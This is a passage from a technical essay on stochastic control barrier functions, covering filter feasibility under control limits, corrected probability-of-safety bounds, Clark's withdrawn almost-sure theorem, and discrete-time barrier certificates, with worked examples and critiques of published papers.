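and where λ = 0 it is u_ref. The division by ‖λ‖² is a risk only near states with λ = 0. If ξ is strictly positive at all such states in D, then λu_ref + ξ is still positive in their neighbourhood, so the filter makes no correction there and nothing jumps. The output is then continuous if λ, ξ and u_ref are. If these are Lipschitz continuous and D is closed and bounded, the output is Lipschitz continuous as well. Nishimura and Hoshino prove the continuity result for a stricter condition that keeps the state inside with certainty, and the argument carries over to AB + kB ≥ 0.

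If ξ is exactly zero where λ = 0, B is feasible but the filter's output can jump. This happens in the balancing example when k = s²/r² and the reference control is always u = 0.5. Just to the left of the centre, this push moves the stick towards the middle, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Just to the right, the condition requires u ≤ −(a + k/2)x, which is almost zero, so the filter cancels the push. The output therefore drops from 0.5 to 0 as x crosses zero. With k = 1, the condition holds with a margin at the centre, and the output is continuous.

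The same thing happens in Nishimura and Hoshino's sine arch example. Their definitions require a continuous control law, which rules out jumps, but in this example they set the decay constant to exactly the smallest value that the peak allows. With their reference control of 1, the filter's correction jumps from 0 to −1 at the centre of the interval, so the law does not meet their definition. Any slightly larger constant would fix this.

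When U is bounded and given by Au ≤ b, the filter's output is continuous if at every state in D some control in U satisfies the barrier condition with strict inequality. Lipschitz continuity needs a further condition, for example that the constraints active at the solution have linearly independent normal vectors.

Lipschitz continuity is desirable because the standard existence theorem for stochastic differential equations assumes it. Wang and colleagues apply that theorem to a control signal u(t), a function of time. However, their barrier condition selects controls based on the state, and their definition assumes that the equation has a solution under these controls.

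In the balancing example, the equation has a unique solution even if the filter is discontinuous. When noise of constant strength acts in every direction, a theorem of Veretennikov guarantees a unique strong solution for any bounded drift, even a discontinuous one. Many machines have noise in only some directions, and a discontinuous filter can then leave the equation without a solution. For example, if x has no noise and the controller sets dx/dt = −1 for x ≥ 0 and dx/dt = +1 for x < 0, no path starting at zero satisfies the equation.

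### When the control does not act on B directly

So far λ has vanished only at isolated states. It can also vanish on a whole region. Consider a car at distance q from a wall, approaching at speed v:

dq = −v dt, dv = u dt + s dW, with |u| ≤ ū

The safe set is q ≥ 0. If we use the distance as the barrier function, B = q, then λ = 0 at every state, because the brakes change the speed immediately but the distance only later. The condition reduces to kq ≥ v, so no control satisfies it at states where v > kq. The distance q has relative degree two, meaning that we have to apply the generator twice before u appears.

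One remedy is to find a B that depends on the speed too. The obvious candidate subtracts the braking distance:

B = q − v²/(2ū)

Without noise, the barrier condition is feasible, since full braking holds B constant while the car moves towards the wall. With noise, the box test gives |v| − v − s²/(2ū) + kB, which equals −s²/(2ū) on the edge of D for every v ≥ 0. This value is negative, so all those states fail the test, and raising k cannot help because B is zero there.

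A small shift solves the problem. Let

B = q − (v + v₀)²/(2ū), with v₀ ≥ s²/(2ū)

The test now gives |v + v₀| − v − s²/(2ū) + kB. Since |v + v₀| is at least v + v₀, this expression is at least v₀ − s²/(2ū) + kB, which is non-negative throughout D. The function is also correct, because B ≥ 0 implies q ≥ 0. The shift moves the one edge state where λ = 0 from a standstill at the wall to a state where the car is moving away at speed v₀, so the drift raises B fast enough to offset the noise. The shift adds little to the distance the car needs. With ū = 5 m/s² and noise that typically changes the speed by 1 m/s in one second, v₀ is 0.1 m/s, and a car approaching at 10 m/s needs 10.2 metres instead of 10.

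Such a B is hard to guess for a complicated system, so other methods build the condition from h step by step. Wang and colleagues define high-order stochastic control barrier functions by setting b₀ = h and applying the generator repeatedly, so that b₁ = Ah, b₂ = A²h and so on, until the control appears at step r. The controller must keep Aʳh ≥ 0, and the system must start where all the earlier functions are positive. Their guarantee is a product of probability factors, one for each level. Each application of the generator takes second derivatives, so h may need to be differentiable 2r times, compared with r times for a noiseless system.

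The starting condition is very restrictive. For the car, b₁ = −v, so the method applies only if the car is already moving away from the wall, which excludes even a car approaching slowly from a kilometre away.

The final inequality can also be infeasible, and this happens in Wang and colleagues' own simulation. A vehicle drives at a constant speed of 2 inside a circle of radius 3, and the control is its turning rate w. With h = 9 − x² − y², the condition works out to

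A²h = 4wρ sin ψ − 8 ≥ 0

where ρ is the distance from the centre and ψ is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the outward direction. If the vehicle heads straight for the centre, sin ψ = 0 and the left side is −8 whatever the turning rate. Yet this vehicle is moving inwards, and apart from a tiny region around the centre it meets the starting condition. At nearby headings the required turning rate exceeds any limit. Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 paths for each noise level and found that their condition kept more of them safe than a high-order version of the usual barrier condition. But a simulated path almost never hits an infeasible heading exactly, so the experiment could not reveal the problem.

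The comparison version adds an allowance at each step. For the car it uses b₁ = k₁q − v, which permits an approach speed of up to k₁q, and then requires Ab₁ + k₂b₁ ≥ 0. The control acts on b₁ at every state, so unlimited brakes always suffice. With limited brakes, the condition is hardest to satisfy when v = k₁q, where it requires ū ≥ k₁²q. For ū = 5 m/s² and k₁ = 0.5 per second, this holds up to 20 metres from the wall. At 20 metres the method allows 10 m/s, while the shifted braking-distance function allows about 14. Doubling k₁ cuts the feasible range to 5 metres. Increasing k₁ makes feasibility harder because it changes the set that the controller has to protect. Increasing k in the ordinary condition makes feasibility easier, since it only loosens the inequality within a fixed D.

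### Barrier functions for machines with weak controls

Control limits matter most for barrier functions that aim to keep the state inside with certainty. These usually take the reciprocal form B = 1/h, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and the controller has to limit its growth. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with dx = (x + u)dt + σ dW and the safe set x < 1. With h = 1 − x, the condition AB ≤ h becomes

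u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h

Without noise, the last term is absent and the required push approaches −1 at the edge. With σ = 0.3, the required push is about −10 at x = 0.99 and its magnitude grows without limit closer to the edge, so the condition is infeasible near the edge for any bounded U.

They also measured the effect in a simulated cruise-control task, where a car follows a slower one and both its speed and the gap between them are noisy. The reciprocal function required peak braking of about 2.6 g. The alternative, which keeps AB ≥ 0 for a linear function of gap and speed, stayed below about 0.6 g. With unlimited braking, 18 of 20 runs were safe with the reciprocal function and 14 of 20 with the alternative. When the researchers capped braking at 0.5 g, these counts fell to 5 and 13. With only 20 runs, the drop from 14 to 13 could be chance, but the drop from 18 to 5 is far too large to be.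 So when force is limited, a controller that guarantees certain safety by assuming unlimited force can be much less safe than one with a weaker guarantee that needs only the force available.

Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) adjust the barrier condition while the machine runs. They note that, under control limits, the parameters of α affect both whether the filter's optimization has a solution and how cautiously the machine behaves. They train an ensemble of neural networks to evaluate candidate parameters, using a test of whether a parameter remains valid over a finite period, and choose parameters online. The machine can then avoid using one cautious setting in every situation, but a learned prediction over a finite horizon is weaker than a proof of feasibility at every state of D.

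Suppose B is fixed and α(B) = kB. If k varies but never exceeds some k_max, every control that the filter accepts in D also satisfies the condition with k_max, so the probability guarantee for k_max still applies. Raising k can make the condition feasible at a state in the interior of D, such as the peak, but not at the edge of D, where only a stronger motor or a different B will help.

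## The probability of staying safe that a valid function guarantees

A valid function does not guarantee that a noisy system stays in D. In the best-known early theorem on the subject, Clark claimed that under any controller that keeps Ah ≥ −h (the barrier condition with B = h and k = 1), the system stays in the safe set for all time with probability one. Clark and Fan (2023) withdrew this claim in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, which gives a counterexample that readers can check by hand.

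The counterexample is uncontrolled Brownian motion, dx = dW, with h(x) = x, so the safe states are x ≥ 0. Since h is linear and the system has no drift, Ah = 0, which is at least −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds. But a path that starts at zero is Gaussian with mean zero at any later time, so it is negative at that time with probability 1/2. Starting further inside the safe set only delays the exit. From x = 1, the probability of having gone negative is 0.32 by time 1 and 0.92 by time 100.

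Clark's proof tries to show that h never falls below an auxiliary process that is easier to bound. It picks a level θ between zero and the starting value of h, divides time into intervals at the moments when h crosses θ, and argues by induction that the claim holds on each interval in turn. This covers all of time only if the crossing times go to infinity, which they do not. A Brownian path that reaches θ crosses it infinitely often within any period afterwards, however short, so all the crossing times coincide. The induction therefore never gets past the first arrival at θ, and does not cover the path from there down to zero.

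Nishimura and Hoshino noticed in 2022 that Clark's theorem contradicted the finite-time analysis of Wang and colleagues. Others missed the contradiction, and So and colleagues list five later papers that rely on the theorem.

### The bound that does hold

Suppose that α(B) = kB and that the controller satisfies AB + kB ≥ 0 throughout D. Let c be the supremum of B on D, and let τ be the exit time, when the state first leaves D. We want a lower bound on the probability that τ exceeds a given horizon T.

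The process M = e^(kt)B(x), where x is the state at time t, has an expected rate of change of e^(kt)(AB + kB), which is never negative in D. M is therefore a submartingale up to the exit time, meaning that its expected future value is never below its present value. If we freeze M at the moment of exit, its expected value at time T is at least its starting value, B(x₀).

Only two things can have happened by time T. If the path has left D, it crossed B = 0 on the way out, because it is continuous, so M is frozen at zero. If the path has stayed in D, M is at most ce^(kT). Therefore

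B(x₀) ≤ ce^(kT) · P(τ > T), or P(τ > T) ≥ (B(x₀)/c) e^(−kT)

If B is correct, this is also a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. For a nonlinear α, the same bound holds with any k for which α(B) ≤ kB on D.

In the balancing example, c = r² = 0.81, and the smallest feasible k is s²/r² = 1/9. With this k, the barrier condition requires a net inward drift of at least |x|/18. The last column of the table gives the actual probability of staying safe under the controller u = −(19/18)x, which supplies exactly this minimum drift.

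| Starting state | Bound, T = 1 | Bound, T = 10 | Actual, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.895 | 0.329 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.228 | 0.277 |
| 0.8 | 0.188 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| 0.89 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Under this controller AB equals −B/9 at every state, so the submartingale inequality becomes an equality. For long horizons, the actual probability of staying safe stays at about 1.22 times the bound. The exponent −kT is therefore exact in this case, and no argument that uses only the barrier condition can improve it. The bound is much looser for short horizons. At T = 1 the actual probability is about 0.995 from the centre and about 0.85 from x = 0.5.

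### The exponent in print

Zhang and colleagues give this bound with e^(−cT) in place of e^(−kT), citing Wang and colleagues, whose proposition also uses e^(−cT). That exponent cannot be right in general, because multiplying B by a positive constant changes c but leaves D, the barrier condition and the ratio B(x₀)/c unchanged.

For the balancing example, starting from the centre with T = 10, the printed formula guarantees a probability of e^(−8.1), or about 0.0003, which is true but too low to be useful. If we divide B by 100, c becomes 0.0081 and the formula guarantees 0.92. That guarantee is false, because the controller in the table stays in D with probability 0.40. The scale of a neural barrier function is largely an accident of training, so the printed formula could err in either direction.

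The error in the exponent probably enters the proof when Wang and colleagues apply a theorem from Harold Kushner's 1960s work on stochastic stability. Before that step, they define V = c − h and correctly derive AV ≤ −kV + kc. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) restates the theorem for a non-negative V with failure level 1. If AV ≤ −αV + β with constants α > 0 and 0 ≤ β ≤ α, the probability that V reaches 1 by time T is at most 1 − (1 − V(x₀))e^(−βT). To use this version, we have to divide V by c so that the exit level becomes 1. The constant term kc then becomes k, which gives α = β = k and the exponent −kT.

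The exponent can also be checked at k = 0. Wang and colleagues prove separately that under a controller that keeps AB ≥ 0, the system stays in D for all time with probability at least B(x₀)/c. The bound with exponent −kT gives the same result when k = 0, but with −cT it still decays as T grows. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) derives a counterpart for discrete-time systems, where the decay rate also sets the exponent and the upper bound on the barrier function appears only as a divisor.

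### Where the system starts, and how to choose k

The bound tends to zero as the starting state approaches the edge of D, so a valid function does not guarantee a single probability, say 1 − η, for every starting state in D. A better proof would not change this, because even if the controller pushes inwards with u = −1 from the start, fewer than one path in ten from x = 0.89 stays in D for a full time unit.

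A designer who needs a single figure has to restrict the starting states. If B is at least b on the initial set, the probability of staying safe is at least (b/c)e^(−kT) from every state in that set. For the balancing example with |x| ≤ 0.5 initially, k = 1/9 and T = 1, this bound is 0.619. This B cannot guarantee a probability of 0.9 over one time unit, because the bound is only 0.895 even at the centre.

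The ratio B(x₀)/c also makes the bound too low for very short times. As T goes to zero, the bound for a start at x = 0.5 goes to 0.69, although the actual probability of staying safe goes to one. We could instead use a function with a wide plateau and steep sides, but it would curve sharply where the plateau meets the sides, and the controller would have to compensate for that curvature.

If B is unbounded above on D, then c is infinite and the bound is zero, as happens with h(x) = x in the Brownian counterexample. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) raises the same difficulty about related conditions. Any non-constant polynomial is unbounded on the whole space, so bounds that need a bounded function may not apply to polynomials when the safe set is unbounded.

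A larger k restricts the reference controller less, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls exponentially as k grows. At x = 0.5 in the balancing example, k = 1 requires only u ≤ −0.03, while k = 1/9 requires u ≤ −0.53. For a start at the centre, reducing k from 1 to 1/9 raises the guaranteed probability from 0.37 to 0.895 at T = 1, and from about 0.00005 to 0.329 at T = 10. A designer who increases k until the safety filter always has a solution may end up with a valid function that guarantees only a negligible probability of staying safe.

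The floor of 1/9 on k is specific to the parabola, and other functions allow a much smaller k. If |u| ≤ 1, the controller that keeps the state in D longest pushes towards the middle with full force at every state. Under this controller, the mean exit time from the centre is about 12,000 time units, by the standard formula. Some function B with the same D therefore satisfies the barrier condition with k of about 0.00008, and its bound from the centre at T = 10 is about 0.999. But only full force towards the middle satisfies the condition for that B, so the filter would override the reference controller almost everywhere. Useful functions lie between these extremes, and checking that a function is valid is not enough to show that it is useful.

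### Conditions that give probability one

Reciprocal barrier functions such as 1/h guarantee safety with probability 1. Clark's definition requires the controller to keep the barrier function's expected growth rate below an increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.

Clark's proof for reciprocal functions used the same induction over crossing times. So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample. They instead proved the result using Tanaka's formula, which extends Itô's formula to functions with corners.

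Nishimura and Hoshino use a weaker condition, A(1/h) ≤ k/h. Under this condition, e^(−kt)/h is a supermartingale, so its expected value never rises. The probability that 1/h reaches a level K by time T is then at most e^(kT)/(K·h(x₀)). The process can reach the edge only if 1/h passes every level K. Since the bound goes to zero as K goes to infinity, the probability of reaching the edge by time T is zero.

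We can rewrite the condition in terms of h to compare it with the ordinary barrier condition. Let σ be the strength of the noise in h, the length of the row vector ∇h·V. Itô's formula gives A(1/h) = −Ah/h² + σ²/h³, so the condition becomes

Ah − σ²/h ≥ −kh

So and colleagues derive a corrected zeroing condition from Clark's reciprocal one. It has the same left side but −h²α₃(h) on the right, where α₃ is the increasing function in Clark's definition. The new term in both versions is σ²/h. If the noise in h stays above a positive level near the edge, this term grows without limit and the controller has to match it. If σ shrinks in proportion to h, the term goes to zero and ordinary controls can be enough.

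An unlimited push is not enough by itself, since it also has to grow fast enough. So and colleagues show this for a scalar process dh = m dt + σ dW in which the ratio of drift to squared noise follows a power law, m/σ² = γh^(−p):

- If p < 1 and σ stays above some positive level, h reaches zero with positive probability.
- If p = 1 and γ ≥ 1/2, h never reaches zero. The same is true if p > 1 and γ > 0.

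For example, with constant noise and m = h^(−1/2), the push becomes infinite at the edge, yet some paths still get there.

The threshold of 1/2 has a geometric explanation. Wang and colleagues note that the distance of a d-dimensional Brownian motion from the origin satisfies an equation of this form, with σ = 1, p = 1 and γ = (d − 1)/2. On a line, γ is 0 and the path keeps returning to the origin. In a plane, γ is 1/2 and the path comes arbitrarily close to the origin without hitting it. In three dimensions, γ is 1 and the path eventually moves away permanently. The corrected condition requires roughly γ = 1 near the edge, twice the minimum.

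Under the lemma as printed, h also stays above some positive level for all time in every case where it never reaches zero. The appendix by So and colleagues contradicts this for p > 1 and for p = 1 with γ = 1/2, where h gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. Such a controller is safe with certainty, but the force it needs will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

### Why bounded control cannot give certainty

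In the balancing example, the noise in B has strength σ = 2s|x|, which is 0.54 at the edge of D. With B in place of h and k = 1, the corrected condition requires u ≤ −9.9 at x = 0.89 and about −91 at x = 0.899. The required force is roughly inversely proportional to the distance from the edge. If |u| ≤ 1, a control that satisfies the condition exists only for |x| up to about 0.715, so 1/B fails as a reciprocal function over the outer fifth of D.

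A different function would not help, because with limited controls the drift stays bounded near the edge while the noise stays at 0.3 (p = 0 in the power law). From every state in D, the chance of leaving within the next time unit is then at least some fixed positive number, so the system eventually leaves with probability one. The best controller with |u| ≤ 1 takes about 12,000 time units on average to fail, which may be long enough for a real task.

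Even with unlimited force, safety is certain only in theory. In the cruise-control simulation by Wang and colleagues, the reciprocal function failed twice under unlimited braking, probably because the simulation moved in steps of 0.0005 seconds. Noise can carry the state out of the safe region within a step, before the controller reacts. A digital controller on a real machine has the same problem.

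The probabilistic barrier function of Nishimura and Hoshino can work with limited force. It requires Ah ≥ bσ²/2, for some b > 0, only where h ≤ μ. In that region e^(−bh) is a supermartingale, from which they conclude that a system that starts with h above μ stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − e^(−bμ).

The proof supports a weaker guarantee than that. It follows the system only until h leaves the strip between 0 and μ, so it bounds the probability that a single visit to the strip ends with the system leaving the safe set, but the system can return to the strip many times.

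In the paper's first example, the system is dx = (u₀ + u)dt + 0.1 dw, the state must stay above 1, and the total push u₀ + u is limited to 1 in either direction. The theorem gives a probability of 0.862 of staying safe for ever. But in the simulation, the reference controller pushes down constantly, and the combined control law pulls the state towards 1.1, close to the edge. The state therefore returns to the strip repeatedly, and the mean exit time is only about 40 time units. Ten simulated paths looked safer than the theorem promised, but so few paths are weak evidence about the long run.

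The result is still useful as a bound on one visit, and it improves quickly as the noise falls. For a visit that starts at the top of the strip, halving the noise lowers the bound on the probability of failure from 0.138 to about 0.0004.

### Sharper bounds over a finite time

Since limited controls rule out certainty in cases like this, recent work has tried to strengthen finite-time bounds. In *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan let the bound vary with time. They seek a non-negative function V that is at least 1 on unsafe states and satisfies AV ≤ λ(t)V. When λ is a negative constant, the probability of being unsafe at time t is at most V(x₀)e^(λt), which falls exponentially.

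One of the paper's examples is dx = −0.5x dt − 0.2x dW with V = x², for which AV = −0.96V. Suppose that |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe and the system starts at x = 0.5. The probability of being unsafe at time 5 is then at most 0.002, but the method only guarantees that the probability of having been unsafe at some moment up to time 5 is at most 0.25. The second bound is the relevant one for a machine that breaks as soon as it enters the unsafe region.

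To design controllers, Ghanbarpour and colleagues require λ ≤ 0 throughout. V itself is then a supermartingale, and the bound V(x₀) holds over any horizon. No such V can give a useful bound for the balancing example with limited controls, because that system is certain to exit eventually. The system in their own example can settle because the noise vanishes at x = 0.

A more general approach starts from the exact answer. Under a fixed controller, let p(x, t) be the probability of staying in D for a time t from state x. This function satisfies the parabolic equation ∂p/∂t = Ap, the same type of equation that describes the spread of heat. It equals 1 at t = 0 inside D and 0 on the edge. Solving the equation exactly is hard in many dimensions, but any function w(x, t) that meets three inequalities is a lower bound on p:

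1. ∂w/∂t ≤ Aw inside D.
2. w ≤ 1 at t = 0.
3. w ≤ 0 on the edge of D.

The proof follows the earlier one. Until a path leaves D, w(x, T − t) never decreases on average. Its final value is at most 1 if the path has stayed in D and at most 0 if it has left. The exponential bound is the special case w = (B/c)e^(−kt).

Other choices can do better. For the balancing example, take

w = 1 − (x⁴ + 6s²x²t + 3s⁴t²)/r⁴

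With no drift, this function satisfies the first inequality with equality, and any inward drift increases Aw. The barrier condition with k = 1/9 forces the drift to point inwards, so the new bound applies to the same safety filter. At T = 1 it gives 0.963 from the centre instead of 0.895, and 0.662 from x = 0.5 instead of 0.619. At T = 10 it is negative and therefore useless, so the exponential bound is better.

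*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) derives a barrier condition by relaxing the parabolic problem, and proves that a function satisfying the condition is enough to verify safety over a finite time. When the system is safe with a strict margin, such a function always exists and can be a polynomial. Failing to find a low-degree polynomial therefore does not show that the system is unsafe, since a higher degree might work. The theorem concerns verification, so it applies most directly once the designer has fixed a controller.

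*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves a similar result for an unlimited time horizon. It assumes uniformly elliptic noise, which acts in every direction with at least some minimum strength. Under such noise, a system with bounded drift cannot stay in a bounded set forever. The result instead concerns the probability that the system reaches a target before it becomes unsafe. That probability can be high even without a time limit, because the system only has to stay safe until it reaches the target.

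## The same two requirements for systems that move in discrete steps

A digital controller reads its sensors and updates its command at fixed intervals, so engineers often model a noisy machine in steps:

x′ = F(x, u, w)

Here x′ is the next state and w is a random disturbance, independent from one step to the next. Most work on such systems follows a convention that goes back to Kushner's research in the 1960s and to a 2007 paper by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas. Its barrier function, S, has the opposite orientation to B: it is small where the system starts and large where it is unsafe. For some constants η and β between 0 and 1, it must meet four conditions:

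1. S(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. S(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. S(x) ≤ η at every initial state.
4. At every safe state, some allowed control satisfies E[S(x′)] ≤ S(x) + β, where E is the average over the disturbance.

If β = 0, S is a supermartingale under any controller that satisfies the fourth condition. Otherwise, the expected value of S may rise by up to β per step.

### The additive bound

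Fix a controller that satisfies the fourth condition. Let Vⱼ(x) be the probability that the system, starting from x, is in an unsafe state now or at any of the next j steps. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, prove by induction that Vⱼ(x) ≤ S(x) + jβ. For j = 0, the left side is 1 at unsafe states and 0 at safe ones, so the first two conditions give the result. For a larger j and a safe x, the system has to take one step and then fail within the remaining j − 1, so

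Vⱼ(x) = E[Vⱼ₋₁(x′)] ≤ E[S(x′)] + (j − 1)β ≤ S(x) + jβ

At an unsafe x, Vⱼ(x) is 1 and S(x) is at least 1. From any initial state, therefore,

P(safe for N steps) ≥ 1 − (η + βN)

With η = 0.05, β = 0.001 and N = 50, the guaranteed probability is 1 − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90. It falls to 0.45 over 500 steps and to zero over 950. With β = 0, it would stay at 0.95 for any number of steps. The guarantee covers the state only at each step, so a system that leaves the safe set and returns between two steps counts as safe.

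### Translating between the two conventions

The function S = 1 − B/c, where c is the largest value of B, converts a continuous-time barrier function B to the new convention. S is 0 where B is largest, 1 on the edge of D and greater than 1 outside D.

| | Continuous time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | B < 0 at unsafe states | S ≥ 1 at unsafe states |
| Initial states | B ≥ b | S ≤ η, with η = 1 − b/c |
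| Feasibility | some u gives AB ≥ −kB | some u gives E[S(x′)] ≤ S(x) + β |
| Probability of safety | (b/c)e^(−kT) | 1 − (η + βN) |

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) states the fourth condition with the same quantifiers as feasibility: for every state there exists an action. Correctness differs slightly at the threshold, since an unsafe state may have S = 1 but not B = 0.

Applying the generator to S and using the barrier condition gives AS = −AB/c ≤ kB/c = k(1 − S) ≤ k. S therefore rises on average by at most kT over a time T, and the additive bound is B(x₀)/c − kT. In the balancing example with k = 1/9, x₀ = 0.5 and T = 1, this is 0.691 − 0.111 = 0.580, compared with 0.619 from the exponential bound. At T = 10 the additive bound is negative, while the exponential one is still 0.228. For the same B and k, the additive bound is never better than the exponential one, because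 it uses the rate k everywhere, while the barrier condition limits the rate to k(1 − S), which is close to zero near the edge of D.

In return, the additive condition is easier to satisfy near the edge. To see by how much, divide time in the balancing example into steps of length Δ = 0.02, so that 50 steps make one time unit:

x′ = x + (x + u)Δ + s√Δ·w, where w is a standard normal variable

Count every state outside D as unsafe, and let S = x²/r². The fourth condition becomes

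(x + (x + u)Δ)² + s²Δ ≤ x² + βr²

At the centre this requires β ≥ s²Δ/r² ≈ 0.0022. With that β, the bound from x = 0.5 over 50 steps is again 0.580, and a control limit of 0.9 is enough, whereas the continuous-time condition needed 0.95. With a limit of only 0.8, the controller cannot keep the average position from drifting outwards near the edge, so the required β rises to 0.0067 and the bound falls to 0.358. With a limit of 0.5, β is 0.020 and the bound is useless.

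For any S with values between 0 and 1, β = 1 satisfies the fourth condition under every control, so feasibility becomes a matter of degree. A weak motor or a badly chosen S gives a low guarantee, whereas the continuous-time test would have returned a counterexample.

The discrete convention involves no generator, so S also doesn't need to be smooth. It may have corners or jumps, which can improve the bound. For example, capping S at 1, so that S = min(x²/r², 1), lowers the expectation near the edge, where the noise can carry the state outside, and leaves the other conditions intact. With a control limit of 0.8, the required β drops back to 0.0022 and the bound rises from 0.358 to 0.580. The benefit shrinks as the steps get shorter.

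### Why the inequality is harder to solve for u

In continuous time, the barrier condition is linear in the control, which is why a safety filter can use a quadratic program. In discrete time it usually isn't. For the balancing example with S = x²/r², the expected change in S over one step is

[2x(x + u)Δ + (x + u)²Δ² + s²Δ] / r²

Dividing by Δ and letting Δ go to zero removes the u² term and leaves the generator. At Δ = 0.02 the u² term remains, and with β = 0.0022 the allowed controls at x = 0.5 run from −50.5 to −0.5. A control below −50.5 would push the stick too far to the other side.

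Here the allowed controls still form an interval, and a solver can handle the constraint easily. In general, if x′ is linear in u with additive noise and S is convex, the expectation is convex in u, so the allowed set has no gaps. But when S is convex, the region where S < 1 is also convex, so it cannot surround an obstacle. For example, a robot might hop along a line to a chosen position, with some error, and have to avoid a post at zero. Landing at −1 or 1 is safe, but the average of those two controls aims the robot at the post. The allowed set is therefore in two pieces, and a local solver may search the wrong one.

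The expectation can also be hard to compute, because it depends on the value of S at every state the noise might lead to. If S and the dynamics are polynomial and the noise is Gaussian, the expectation can be computed from the moments of the noise. If S is a neural network, it has no closed form. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, divide the states and disturbances into small boxes and bound the network on each box by linear functions, whose expectations they can compute. Their network, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, certified a vehicle model as safe with probability 0.87. For the same model, sum-of-squares optimization either certified a probability of zero or ran out of computing resources.

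A concave S makes the expectation much easier to bound. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, show that under suitable assumptions on the dynamics we can then replace each random input by its mean. One of their examples is a water tank with random rainfall and uncertain demand. If the only danger is overflow and the tank does not run dry, S can be the water level divided by the capacity, and only the mean rainfall matters. The method does not suit the balancing example, which has unsafe states on both sides. A concave function that is at least 1 on both sides is at least 1 everywhere in between, so η could not be below 1.

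### Barrier functions as approximate dynamic programming

The recursion in the proof of the additive bound is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem by working backwards from the last step. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, use dynamic programming to explain what a barrier function approximates. The exact calculation starts from the indicator function of the unsafe set, which is 1 at unsafe states and 0 at safe ones. At each step backwards, it picks for every state the control that minimizes the expected value at the next state. After N steps, this gives the smallest achievable probability of failure, but computing it would require a separate optimization at each of infinitely many states.

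A barrier function avoids this by starting from a function S that lies above the indicator and replacing the backward calculation with a single number, β. Both simplifications lose accuracy, and reducing one loss can increase the other. Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrate this with a random walk x′ = x + w, where w has standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, the initial set is |x| ≤ 0.25, and the horizon is 10 steps. If S is the indicator itself, η is zero, but a state at the edge of the safe set leaves it in one step with probability 1/2, so β is 0.5 and the bound is useless. A fourth-degree polynomial from a sum-of-squares solver gives a bound of 0.8275.

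Choosing S = x² gives a slightly better bound of 0.8375, since its expected rise is exactly 0.01 per step at every state and η = 0.0625. The solver's figure is therefore not the best that a fourth-degree polynomial can achieve. The true probability is about 0.99.

The main alternative, a finite abstraction, divides the safe set into cells, bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and then does the backward calculation on the cells. For the random walk, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtain 0.756 with cells of width 0.1, worse than either polynomial, and 0.975 with cells of width 0.02. They prove that this method converges to the true optimum as the cells shrink, and that barrier functions with a single β generally do not. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, while a barrier function requires only one optimization, though often a hard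 one.

One way to recover accuracy is to use a different function at each step. Mazouz and colleagues let S and β depend on the number of steps remaining, so the failure bound becomes η plus the sum of the βs. On an unstable system with two state variables and a horizon of 20 steps, a single polynomial of degree 24 gave a lower bound of 0.19 on the probability of safety. A sequence of lower-degree polynomials gave 0.89 in about an eighth of the time. For a system with one state variable, x′ = 1.05x + w, the bounds were 0.82 and 0.90. These two figures can only be right if the stated noise level of 0.01 is a standard deviation. If it were a variance, as the notation suggests, a system starting at x = 0.1 would be outside the safe set at step 20 with probability above 0.2, which contradicts both bounds. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the true probability of safety is almost exactly 1, so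 even the better bound is loose.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes another relaxation, the k-inductive certificate, where k is the number of steps, not the decay rate. The certificate's expected value may rise by a limited amount in a single step, as long as it is no higher after any k consecutive steps than before them.

### Searching for the function and the controller together

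So far we have taken S as given and looked for a control at each state. Designers usually have neither S nor a controller, and searching for both at once is hard because the expectation in the fourth condition depends on both. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the joint problem is generally nonconvex. Many methods therefore alternate between improving S for a fixed controller and improving the controller for a fixed S.

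*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* tries to avoid the alternation. It divides the safe set into K cells. S has a constant value bᵢ on cell i and equals 1 outside the safe set, and the controller applies the same control uᵢ throughout cell i. The expectation is then a finite sum, and the fourth condition at a state x in cell i becomes

Σⱼ bⱼ · P(x′ in cell j) + P(x′ unsafe) ≤ bᵢ + β

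The problem is hard because the unknown bⱼ multiplies a probability that depends on the unknown uᵢ. The method bounds each probability above and below by linear functions of x and u, and requires the inequality to hold for the worst probabilities within those bounds. Linear-programming duality turns this worst case into a minimization over new variables. The paper concludes that one linear program finds the best S and the best controller of this form, with no loss.

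The derivation has a gap at this last step. The new variables multiply the controls, which would make the problem nonconvex again. The program includes a constraint that forces these products to cancel, but then the controls appear only in their own limits, so the program has no basis for choosing one allowed control over another. The paper's plots show controllers that steer away from an obstacle, so the code presumably handles this step differently. I treat the results below as evidence that the approach can find good controllers, but not that it finds the best ones.

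All the experiments use 50 steps and aim for a probability of 0.95:

| System | Cells | Guaranteed probability | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 variables | 81 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
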